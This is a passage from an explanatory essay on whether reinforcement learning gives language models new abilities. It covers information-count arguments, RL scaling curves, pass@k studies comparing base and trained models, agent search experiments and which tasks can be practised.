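On his estimate, even if half of all training compute went to reinforcement learning, that half might supply 0.01% of the information. He also gave an example with invented numbers, in which a random network has a chance of 1 in $10^{100}$ of completing some task, imitation raises it to 1 in 1,000, and practice then raises it to 90%. Imitation multiplies the chance by $10^{97}$, which is about 322 bits of selection. Practice multiplies it by 900, which is about 10 bits. As Byrnes says, those last 10 bits turn a model that is useless for the task into a useful one.

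Byrnes also inferred that reinforcement learning accounts for a similarly tiny share of the changes to the weights, unless the step sizes differ drastically. This doesn't follow from the information count, because the advantage, though only one number, multiplies a direction computed from every token in the attempt. A single bit can therefore in principle change as many weights as a page of pretraining text does. Several earlier studies support his conclusion better, because they measured trained models directly and found that the changes from reinforcement learning are small and sparse.

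Byrnes's next piece of evidence is that models still reason in readable language. The checker doesn't grade the reasoning, so nothing in the reward keeps it in English, and heavy optimisation ought to push it towards strings that make sense only to the model. Some of the reasoning is odd, but most still looks like human writing. Byrnes concludes that practice has not transformed models the way years of study transform a mathematician, whose later notes would baffle her younger self.

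This evidence is weaker than it looks. R1-Zero began to mix languages, and DeepSeek then fine-tuned its successor to be readable, so the successor's reasoning is legible partly because DeepSeek chose to make it so. A model could also think in new ways but write in familiar words, as a chess master does when explaining a move. Byrnes accepts that familiar language could hide some new ways of thinking, but argues that it could not hide a total transformation.

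Finally, Byrnes points out that the laboratories still pay for human-made material to imitate, especially worked reasoning by experts, which would be strange if practice could replace it. It is hard to tell how much they spend on this material. One estimate of 10 to 15 billion dollars a year per company covers "data" in a sense that includes practice environments, and Byrnes could not separate the two. The continued spending shows that imitation is still worth paying for, but it doesn't show that practice couldn't replace it. His best argument is still the information count, which assumes that every bit is equally useful.

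### What a few bits can do

Some bits of information are far more useful than others. One reply to Byrnes was that a complete reinforcement learning algorithm, with all the usual refinements, fits into about 500 lines of code, while a record of what every bakery is famous for would take up far more space and be of little use. A general skill, such as noticing that an approach has failed and trying another, might be equally short to describe. If pretraining supplies the facts and practice improves a compact procedure for using them, practice could account for much of a model's ability while supplying only a tiny share of its information.

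Experiments on small updates support this. Thinking Machines Lab used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of extra numbers. When the model had to imitate a large dataset, small sets couldn't hold enough information, and learning slowed down. In reinforcement learning, the smallest standard set, about 3 million numbers for a model with 8 billion weights, did as well as training every weight. Even this set had more than enough capacity in theory, because 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems yield at most 320,000 bits of information.

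Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. To each weight matrix $W$ in the model they added a correction

$$\Delta W = U\Sigma M V^{\top},\qquad M = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a standard factorisation of $W$, and the $P_i$ are random matrices fixed in advance. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many weight matrices can share. With 13 of these numbers (26 bytes), reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning reached 84%. On six mathematics tests, most of them harder, training 196 numbers gave 87% of the average improvement from training all 7.6 billion weights.

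Morris and colleagues attribute the gap to what the model has to store under each method. A worked solution contains the useful idea along with its author's phrasing, layout and habits, and fine-tuning doesn't distinguish between them, so the model has to absorb everything. In reinforcement learning, the effects of irrelevant features cancel out over many attempts, while whatever leads to success is repeatedly reinforced. The fine-tuning in this comparison used solutions that the model had not written, and Morris and colleagues note that the result might differ for solutions in the model's own style.

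The experiment supports both sides. A 26-byte update can evidently raise a score by 15 percentage points, which counts against measuring the value of practice in bits. But 26 bytes is too little to hold the mathematics the problems require. The mathematical knowledge must already have been in the model, and the update changed how the model used it, much as Byrnes would expect. Morris and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems, and Llama models needed more trained numbers to reach the same score.

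Two days after Byrnes's post, Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, offered a fuller explanation in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Millidge had accepted the argument from information but was puzzled by how quickly reinforcement learning works in practice. It often takes a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly within a few hundred or thousand updates. Gains can appear after ten updates, whereas pretraining achieves almost nothing in that many.

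Millidge's answer is that pretraining supplies many bits, but about the wrong thing. Predicting the exact wording of a web page matters little, and the corrections that improve such predictions are noise for any particular task. After long pretraining, this noise drowns out whatever would improve the task further, and the weights keep shifting without settling. When developers cut the step size late in pretraining, the noise falls and the model suddenly improves within hundreds or thousands of updates. That improvement is spread over everything in the training text, while reinforcement learning similarly reduces the noise but concentrates the improvement on the tasks that earn rewards. Millidge thinks this is also why the resulting models are so uneven.

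When a model is fine-tuned on its own successful attempts, the only new information it gets about the task is that those attempts passed. By the Thinking Machines proof, this is no more information than reinforcement learning provides. One of Millidge's arguments is therefore weak. He says that information per token isn't what counts, because this kind of fine-tuning gives a correction at every token and yet does worse than reinforcement learning in practice. Comparing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on other people's solutions, as Morris and colleagues do, is the better test. The one bit from each attempt also reaches the weights with noise, because the update spreads it over thousands of tokens, most of which had nothing to do with the result. Millidge concedes in a footnote that this noise may sometimes be worse than the noise in pretraining.

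He also concedes the main point about quantity, that reinforcement learning works when the model is already a few bits away from success and could not teach a language from scratch. Laboratories have therefore come to rely on "mid-training", a stage of imitation on material resembling the tasks to come, such as records of an agent using tools. This raises the success rate enough for practice to be informative and leaves less for practice to teach. On this account, a language model hardly explores at all. When it lacks a behaviour it needs, developers add examples of that behaviour to the data. Byrnes recommended the essay and found nothing in it that contradicted his own.

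Patel has since suggested, in a June 2026 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, that the low bit count may be an advantage. Training then changes the model only as much as the outcome requires, which should help the model keep its other abilities. Ord expects a loss of breadth. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, so early models kept surprising their makers with new skills. Ord predicted in 2025 that this would happen less as practice on selected tasks took over.

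### What the laboratories' spending implies

Practice is a poor source of information, so it seems odd that companies devote so much computing power to it. DeepSeek used little at first, with R1-Zero's reinforcement learning taking 3.75% as much computing power as its pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3's reinforcement learning as for that of o1, its first reasoning model. Ord reports in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 included a chart suggesting that the company had used as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Companies rarely publish such figures. In 2026 Byrnes guessed that reinforcement learning took 20% of all training compute, and allowed that it could be over half.

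A sensible laboratory moves computing power between kinds of training until the last hour spent on each is equally useful. If reinforcement learning gets a fifth of the total, its last hour must be about as useful as the last hour of pretraining. Critics of Byrnes took this as evidence against him, and in response he changed one of his headings to refer to the information in each hour of training instead of the contribution to ability.

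But the last hour of practice can be worth as much as the last hour of pretraining even if pretraining has contributed far more in total. Pretraining has steeply diminishing returns. By a common rule of thumb, ten times the computing power removes only about 11% of the prediction error that further training could still remove. A company that has already pretrained a model on trillions of tokens may therefore gain more by spending its next hour of computing on practice, even though almost everything the model knows came from pretraining. Byrnes adds that companies at the frontier have no cheaper way to get the same improvement, because there is no better model to copy. The spending therefore shows that practice is valuable now, but how long it stays valuable depends on how its returns change as laboratories do more of it.

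### How returns grow with more practice

Khatri and colleagues carried out the first large study of this question, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). They trained models on mathematics problems and tracked the success rate on 1,000 similar problems held back from training. An S-shaped curve fitted the results well:

$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0)\cdot\frac{1}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^{B}}$$

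$R_0$ is the success rate at the start and $R_C$ the rate after an amount $C$ of computing power. $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, $C_{mid}$ is the computing power at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. If $B$ is 2, roughly the value for the best recipe in one set of comparisons, the model has made 90% of its gain at three times $C_{mid}$ and 99% at ten times, after which more practice of the same kind adds almost nothing.

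In their longest run, on an 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The later results fell close to the prediction. Their best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61, higher than the published recipes they compared it with.

Much of the study is about what changes the ceiling. The program that generates attempts and the program that updates the weights calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which corrupts the ratio $\rho$ in the training formula. To reduce this error, the last step of the calculation can be done at higher precision, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Larger batches of problems and room for longer reasoning also raised the ceiling, but slowed early progress. A larger model had a much higher ceiling, and outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of its reinforcement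 learning compute. Many other popular refinements mostly changed how fast a model approached its ceiling.

These ceilings apply to one model practising repeatedly on one collection of some 52,000 problems, so they don't show where reinforcement learning in general must stop. The formula also assumes a ceiling, which is reasonable for a score that can't exceed 100%. Still, the pattern fits poorly with the idea that practice leads to further practice, because the gains within each run were heading for a plateau, and the researchers had to change the recipe, the model or the length of the reasoning to reach a higher one.

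Ord used charts that OpenAI had published for o1 and o3 to estimate how much more computing models need to improve. Letting a finished model work 100 times longer typically raised its score on tests such as the AIME competition from about 20% to 80%. On the o1 chart, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%, about half the gain. At that rate, climbing from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The o3 chart showed a similar rise, from 26% to 88%, over a 10,000-fold increase.

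He then extended the comparison to pretraining. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Other researchers had estimated that such a step improves a model about as much as letting it work 1,000 times longer. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten to produce the same gain as longer working time, so matching the step through practice alone would take about 1,000,000 times more practice.

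The early increases added little to the total cost because they started from so little. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold, from 1% to 10% of the pretraining cost, raises the total by about a tenth. Once the two costs are equal, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining cost, or 5.5 times as much. In October 2025 Ord concluded that these cheap increases were almost over, and that later gains would have to come mainly from letting models work longer on each task.

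The estimate rests on a few charts from one company, mostly for a single competition, and the original o1 charts had no numbers on the axis for computing power. It also treats the training recipe as fixed, although Khatri and colleagues found that a better recipe can reach scores that a worse one cannot reach with any amount of computing power. Progress also did not stall, since the OpenAI system that solved a Millennium Prize problem in autumn 2026 went well beyond any model of the year before. But that system worked on the problem for 88 hours, and Ord expected longer working time to keep improving results, so the achievement does not show how much the additional practice contributed.

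A more direct test came in October 2026, when *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler rule in which every tenfold increase in practice adds the same number of points. Meta had reported gains that followed this simpler rule for its Muse Spark model in April. The rule has no ceiling, but equal gains still need ever larger amounts of practice, as Ord argued. Cheng and colleagues trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 in coding. They fitted both curves to the first 200 updates, then continued training to 350, nearly doubling the computing power used.

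Over the first 200 updates the two curves were nearly indistinguishable, because the middle of an S-curve is almost straight. After that, the copy trained only on mathematics stayed close to the straight line, while the other began to level off. The predictions were accurate for mathematics but less so for coding and planning tests. Each kind of training was run only once, so the difference between the two copies could be due to chance. A doubling is also far too small a range to test Ord's factor of 10,000.

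## Whether practice produces abilities the base model lacked

The scaling studies measured how fast a model's success rate rises with practice, but a higher rate doesn't show whether the model gained new abilities. A model that improves from 30% to 60% on a test may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may have become more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. In the second case, pretraining would set the limit on what practice can achieve. Since 2025, researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem to see whether it eventually solves it.

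### Many attempts at one problem

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. With $k = 1$ it is the ordinary success rate. An estimate from exactly $k$ attempts would be very noisy, so researchers generate a larger number $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick $k$ attempts out of $n$, and the numerator is the number of ways to pick only failures. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and 2 are correct. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so pass@3 is $1 - 56/120 \approx 0.53$. A simpler method treats 2 in 10 as the model's true success rate and calculates $1 - 0.8^3 \approx 0.49$, but this estimate is too low on average. The counting formula is unbiased, meaning that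 its estimates are correct on average.

Researchers then average pass@k over a set of problems, and the averages of two models can cross as $k$ grows. Suppose a set has two problems, and a base model solves each of them in one attempt out of ten. After practice, it solves one of them 60% of the time and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 has risen from 10% to 30%, but the base model is ahead from seven attempts upwards, and at 50 attempts it leads by 99% to 50%. Crossing curves are a sign that practice has left the model unable to solve some problems it could solve before. If the trained model stays ahead at large $k$, either it has gained an ability or $k$ is still too small for the base model to catch up.

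### The base models overtake

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on a wide range of models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion. They compared each with a version that other researchers had trained with GRPO on school and competition problems. Both versions got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt.

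With one attempt per problem, the trained versions solved more problems than the base models on all six sets. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every set. On Minerva, a set with many physics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues ran some comparisons with up to 1,024 attempts. They also tested two models with stronger training recipes, including ByteDance's DAPO model. These were nearly 30% ahead with one attempt but also lost their lead as attempts increased. Tests on programming and on mathematics with diagrams showed the same pattern.

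Yue and colleagues also tracked a training run, in which pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. With each of the six training algorithms they tried, the trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that its trained version solved. They concluded that current practice makes a model find its existing solutions faster but lose some others.

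The paper tested whether the solutions themselves were new by measuring how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers. Those answers looked like ones the base model often gives. But this check covered only two AIME problems, with 16 answers each, so it is much weaker evidence than the curves.

A 7-billion-weight Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions scored well above its base model at every $k$. The small model could evidently learn more than its own practice had taught it. The result is weaker evidence about practice in general, because DeepSeek-R1 had been through a great deal of reinforcement learning, starting from a far larger base model.

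Pass@k tests the limits of what a model can solve, but it is a poor guide to usefulness, because someone with 1,024 answers, one of them right, still has to find out which one. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce the solution given an astronomically large number of attempts, but their finding is interesting because 128 or 1,024 attempts were enough for the base models.

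### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A checker that looks only at final answers will sometimes pass a lucky guess, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance ($1 - 0.999^{1024}$) of including the right one.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore kept the same formula but used $c$ to count only attempts in which both the answer and the reasoning were right. They compared the Qwen2.5 base model with 32 billion weights to its DAPO-trained version, and used a DeepSeek model with 8 billion weights to judge every solution several times.

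The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the stricter measure for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, at every $k$ up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on two easier sets, since the base model soon found sound solutions to those problems. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

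Wen and colleagues also give a short proof of why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound reasoning ends in a right answer, $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group of attempts, the average GRPO advantage is

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{for sound reasoning}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{for flawed reasoning}$$

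If $p = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, then 26% of the answers are right and $\sigma \approx 0.44$. A sound attempt gets about +1.46 on average and a flawed one about −0.36, so sound reasoning becomes more common. This fails if a habitual error produces right answers more often than sound reasoning does, which Wen and colleagues admit can happen. The proof also holds only if $p$ is above zero, so it describes how practice strengthens sound reasoning that the model already sometimes produces, which Yue and colleagues would not dispute.

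Yue and colleagues also checked for guessing. They read the solutions to the AIME problems that each model rarely solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are too small to settle the question, and the 8-billion-weight judge also makes mistakes. Guessing is less likely to explain the programming results, because a guess almost never passes a full set of tests. It probably inflates the base models' scores on AIME, but it doesn't account for the whole pattern.

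### Longer practice

Another explanation is that the researchers stopped too soon. In 2025, NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) project trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer, and on more than mathematics. It used GRPO with refinements like DAPO's, and it replaced the reference model with a newer one from time to time so that the model in training could keep changing. The developers claimed that the trained model had found solution paths missing from the starting model, including on tasks where the starting model failed on every attempt. Byrnes thought the claim might be true but that the paper had not proved it, and he noted that the charts stopped at 256 attempts.

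Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, gave the models far more attempts, up to 8,192 per question in mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles. Four of them had also been authors of the ProRL paper. For each question they recorded whether the model solved it at least once before reinforcement learning, after it, both or neither:

| Model | Solved only after | Solved only before | Share of earlier successes lost |
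|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 48 | 175 | 6.8% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 26 | 86 | 3.1% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 28 | 56 | 2.0% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 8 | 23 | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 16 | 23 | 0.9% |

Losses exceeded gains for every model, but the larger models lost much less. For the last model, the difference between losses and gains is small enough to be due to chance.

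On puzzles, the trained model's lead over its starting model sometimes disappeared, sometimes reversed and sometimes lasted when both were given more attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of the questions in one attempt and its starting model solved 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved all of them. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024. On three other kinds of puzzle, an earlier version of ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts. Practice can therefore bring new problems within reach, as ProRL's developers claimed, but their own model lost the ability to solve about four problems for every one it gained.

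After practice, models stop solving some problems they could solve before because their answers become more alike. Across five sets of mathematics problems, ProRL's average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, while the variety of its final answers, measured as entropy, fell by about half. Less variety helps when the model's most common answer is right, but the model rarely gives a different answer when that one is wrong.

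Wu and colleagues also trained two copies of a base model on the same mathematics problems, one by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning. With one attempt at each Minerva question, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 41% and the fine-tuned model solved 36%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model solved 67%, the base model 63%, and the model trained by reinforcement learning 55%, so reinforcement learning had reduced the range of questions the model could solve, while fine-tuning had increased it.

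ProRL started from a small Qwen model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. This was not strictly a base model, because it had picked up some of the results of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning. Comparing ProRL with it shows what another round of practice added, but not what DeepSeek-R1's earlier practice had contributed.

### Problems chosen to be out of reach

Ordinary tests leave little room to show new abilities, because many base models can already solve nearly every problem in them if given enough attempts. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a test from problems that models had failed to solve. They started with 53,682 competition problems at high-school level and removed those whose answers a program might misjudge. They then kept the problems that a 7-billion-weight reasoning model had failed 16 times, provided that a stronger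 model's answer matched the reference answer, as a check that the reference was right. Finally, they gave each of 21 open models 1,024 attempts at each remaining problem. The final test has 181 problems, and each model has its own list of the ones it never solved. Most of the problems are not especially hard for people, with a median difficulty of 4 out of 10.

A problem counts as an expansion if a model solves it after training but never did before. The two versions of ProRL solved 7.8% and 9.6% of the 115 problems that their starting model had never solved. Skywork-OR1 solved 21% of 99 such problems, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues attribute its higher rate to a training recipe that kept its attempts varied. Two models trained to imitate a stronger teacher's long solutions solved 59% and 66% of the problems that their own base models had failed. The gap is wide, although the comparison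 is loose because the base models and training data differed.

These percentages probably overstate the trained models' gains somewhat. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, so the starting model would probably solve a few of the problems too if it had another 1,024 attempts. Even so, this test agrees with the earlier ones that practice lets a small model solve a few new problems, and that learning from a good teacher lets it solve many more.

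### Agents that look things up

In all these tests, the model is given a question and answers it. An agent with a search tool can also take several steps in sequence, and more attempts don't always make up for a missing step. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to search for the film, then search for the director by name. If it can search only once per attempt, extra attempts don't help much.

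Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore used a measure called pass@(k,T), which varies both the number of attempts, $k$, and the number of rounds of tool use allowed in each, $T$. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model with GRPO on 200 questions that each need two searches, and trained another copy by supervised fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same questions. The search tool covered only ten paragraphs per question, two of them relevant.

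On questions where the second search depends on the first, the original model solved 36.3% with one attempt and the trained model 33.5%. The trained model caught up at about four attempts, and its lead then grew. With 64 attempts and five rounds, the trained model solved 81 of 100 questions, the original 77 and the fine-tuned copy 73. This is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that practice with tools does teach new abilities.

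The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The model that had practised solved five questions that the original never did, and failed one that the original had solved. If each of those six questions had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The comparison with the fine-tuned copy gives stronger evidence. The model that had practised solved nine questions that the copy did not, and the copy solved one that the model did not. By the same calculation, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

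Sixty-four attempts are also too few to rule out the original model catching up. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 base model with its GRPO-trained version on 120 AIME problems. The trained model led by more than 8 points at 64 attempts, but its lead shrank to 4.6 points at 128 and was gone at 256.

Zhai and colleagues report that the trained agent made about as many useful searches as before, and that the base model assigned high probability to its search terms. The agent had mainly become better at drawing an answer from the results. They describe this as a shift of probability among strategies the model already had, which leaves open whether it should be called a new ability.

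### What practice changes in a solution

If the base model already had most of the strategies, something else must account for the large gains in single attempts. Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause by letting the base model write solutions with occasional help from the trained one. Both models read the same unfinished solution, and the base model continued it unless they disagreed on the most likely next token, in which case the program inserted the trained model's choice.

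The base and trained models disagreed on the next token at only about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's tokens at those positions raised the base model's success rate on the AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. Those few tokens therefore accounted for nine-tenths of the gain, and the base model could write the rest. The trained model always began with "Alright", and making the base model begin the same way recovered 35% of the gain.

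The later decisions are hard to imitate with fixed rules. The trained model wrote "Wait" nearly six times per solution, often just before checking for a mistake, whereas the base model hardly used the word. But when Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, such as a new heading after a formula, the success rate fell to 4.5%. Three-quarters of the replacements in successful solutions were ordinary changes of wording, and less than 3% were pauses and openings. A sampling method that favours the base model's most probable answers gave only small gains on easier problems and no consistent gain on AIME, so practice had done more than raise the probability of answers that were already likely.

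This supports an earlier finding by Constantin Venhoff and others, in *Base models know how to reason, thinking models learn when* (2025). During a long solution, a model can continue, go back, re-examine an assumption or switch methods. It learns all these moves from human text, but the text gives it little guidance on which one to make after its own mistakes, so it learns that through practice. Byrnes assumes by default that this is what reinforcement learning does, though he notes that the evidence comes from older, smaller models.

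With 256 attempts, the base model with borrowed tokens also solved more of the problems (67.5%) than the trained model (61.4%) or the base model alone (61.6%). Its lead over the trained model probably isn't chance, though its lead over the base model could be. A model can therefore make better decisions and still produce a wide range of solutions, and the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may be a defect of current training methods that developers can fix.

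### Twenty steps

Part of the dispute is about what it means for a model to lack an ability. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps, all of which must be right, and a base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem on average once in $10^{20}$ attempts, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion attempts per second. If practice then raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time, because $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$.

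Byrnes had a case like this in mind when he doubted ProRL's claim. The model could already take every step before practice, and practice only made it more reliable. In a test with any practical number of attempts, the ability would still seem to appear out of nothing, but he would not call this greater reliability a new solution path. Long problems don't change his count of bits either, since a network with random weights would have a far smaller chance of success than $10^{-20}$.

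Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, accept the same arithmetic but draw the opposite conclusion. They define an ability by whether the model can solve a problem in a realistic number of attempts. A problem is out of reach if the success rate is below about 2.3%, roughly the highest rate compatible with 128 failures in a row, and solvable if the rate is above 12.5%, or one success in eight attempts. If practice raises a model's success rate on each step of a five-step problem from 30% to 70%, its success rate on the whole problem rises from 0.24% to 16.8%. The problem moves from out of reach to solvable, so for practical purposes the model has gained an ability.

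One study tested this with four invented systems of symbols, each with its own rules for combining them. One system behaves like the turns of a Rubik's cube. The models practised only single operations, 3,200 in each system, and then faced problems that needed two to five in a row. A model's success rate on these longer problems correlated with the product of its success rates on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Practice on single operations had carried over to sequences the models had never practised. Some skills got worse, since training optimises average performance, which can rise even when performance on particular problems falls.

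However, Yue and colleagues' definition depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a success rate of 0.24% has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, but a 92% chance in 1,024. By their definition, the model had the ability all along. For the twenty-step problem, by contrast, no feasible test would reveal the solution.

Byrnes's standard is too strict if becoming more reliable can't count as learning something new, because then no learner that starts with a full set of possible actions can ever learn anything new. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model gives every possible token a probability above zero, so in principle it can produce any text. Similarly, a chess player who moves at random can in principle play any sequence of legal moves. If each position allows about 30 moves, such a player makes 40 perfect moves in a row roughly once in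 $10^{59}$ games. AlphaZero started out as almost exactly that player, and practice only made good moves more likely, yet nobody concludes that it learned nothing new.

Byrnes's position is still reasonable as a claim about degree. AlphaZero built all its chess knowledge through practice, whereas a language model gets its knowledge from human text, and practice then adjusts how the model uses it. The useful measurement is how likely the base model is to take each necessary step when it is needed. Practice can make a step reliable if that chance is one in ten, but is unlikely to if it is one in a billion.

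Gains can build on each other when the individual steps are within the model's reach. As the model becomes reliable on problems of two or three steps, it starts to solve some longer ones. The problems it can solve could keep getting longer with no obvious limit, but the solutions would still depend on ideas that the base model already produces occasionally.

### The mathematics of 2026

The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion weights and worked on problems with known answers. During 2026, far stronger models solved problems that mathematicians had not. The largest batch came from an unreleased OpenAI model, which wrote 722 manuscripts containing solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them a day after release because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz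 reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. AI also solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November.

These results rule out the crudest version of the sceptical case, in which language models only repeat what people have written, because no model can have copied a proof that did not exist. They don't directly contradict Yue and colleagues, whose limit is whatever the base model can produce in many attempts. That may include things no person has thought of. But the limit is very wide if it includes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

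It is much harder to say what part reinforcement learning played. OpenAI has not released the October model, so outsiders can't give its base model 1,024 attempts at the same problems. There is no public breakdown of how much practice the model had, on which tasks, or how much it learned by imitating expert solutions. At least two other things also changed at the same time, as models worked for longer on each problem and OpenAI's base models improved quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR calculated that the base models' error in predicting unseen text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

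Extending the twenty-step calculation to a longer proof gives some reason to think that practice mattered a great deal. A proof with 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts if each step is 99% reliable, and 37% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable. This exaggerates the difficulty, because a model that checks its work can find an error and go back. But practice seems to teach models to do this at the right moment, and a base model that rarely does so would be unlikely to finish a proof that long. The calculation can't show whether practice also supplied any of the ideas.

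Byrnes proposed a way to judge that from the results. In July he discussed an earlier AI result on a geometry problem called the unit distance conjecture. Mathematicians with the right background could understand the solution quickly using concepts they already had. He contrasted this with the 200 years of new concepts behind modern number theory. A long proof can be new and still use only familiar concepts, so counting solved problems does not answer his objection. Better evidence would be a proof that experts could follow only after learning concepts the model had introduced. People also chose the problems, and finding a proof is a different skill from seeing which questions are worth asking.

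## Which tasks can be practised, and whether the skill transfers

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can check an answer or a formal proof quickly, and a model can attempt the same problem as often as its developers like. Most paid work lacks at least one of these advantages. How much language models can learn from practice therefore depends on how much other work developers can turn into exercises, and on whether skill gained from those exercises transfers to the rest.

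### Checkable and repeatable tasks

In a June 2026 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel tries to explain why models had improved much more slowly at operating a computer, by clicking through websites and forms, than at coding. The gap is puzzling because the results are easy to check, since the agent either ordered the right item or didn't. Patel says that models see far less good visual material than text in pretraining, and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens of the context window. He thinks people underrate a third explanation, which he calls grindability. A task is grindable if a model can attempt it thousands of times, in parallel, from exactly the same starting point.

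Agents can practise coding at scale because a developer can make a thousand identical copies of a software project with a missing feature and set an agent to work in each. But a thousand agents can't practise buying things on Amazon's real website, because Amazon would detect and block them.

The identical starting point matters because GRPO assigns credit by comparing attempts at the same task. If eight agents start from the same state, the differences between their scores come mostly from what they did. If prices and stock change between attempts, one agent may succeed only because its item was available, and the training program will then reinforce whatever that agent did. More attempts would average out this luck, but a live website doesn't allow them.

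Tasks can meet either condition without the other:

| Task | Can someone check the result? | Can a model repeat it from the same start? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug in a project with tests | Yes, within minutes | Yes |
| Buying an item on a live website | Yes, at once | Only in a copy of the site |
| Writing a persuasive essay | Only by judgement | Yes |
| Winning an election | Yes, after months | No |
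| Building a company | Yes, after years | No |

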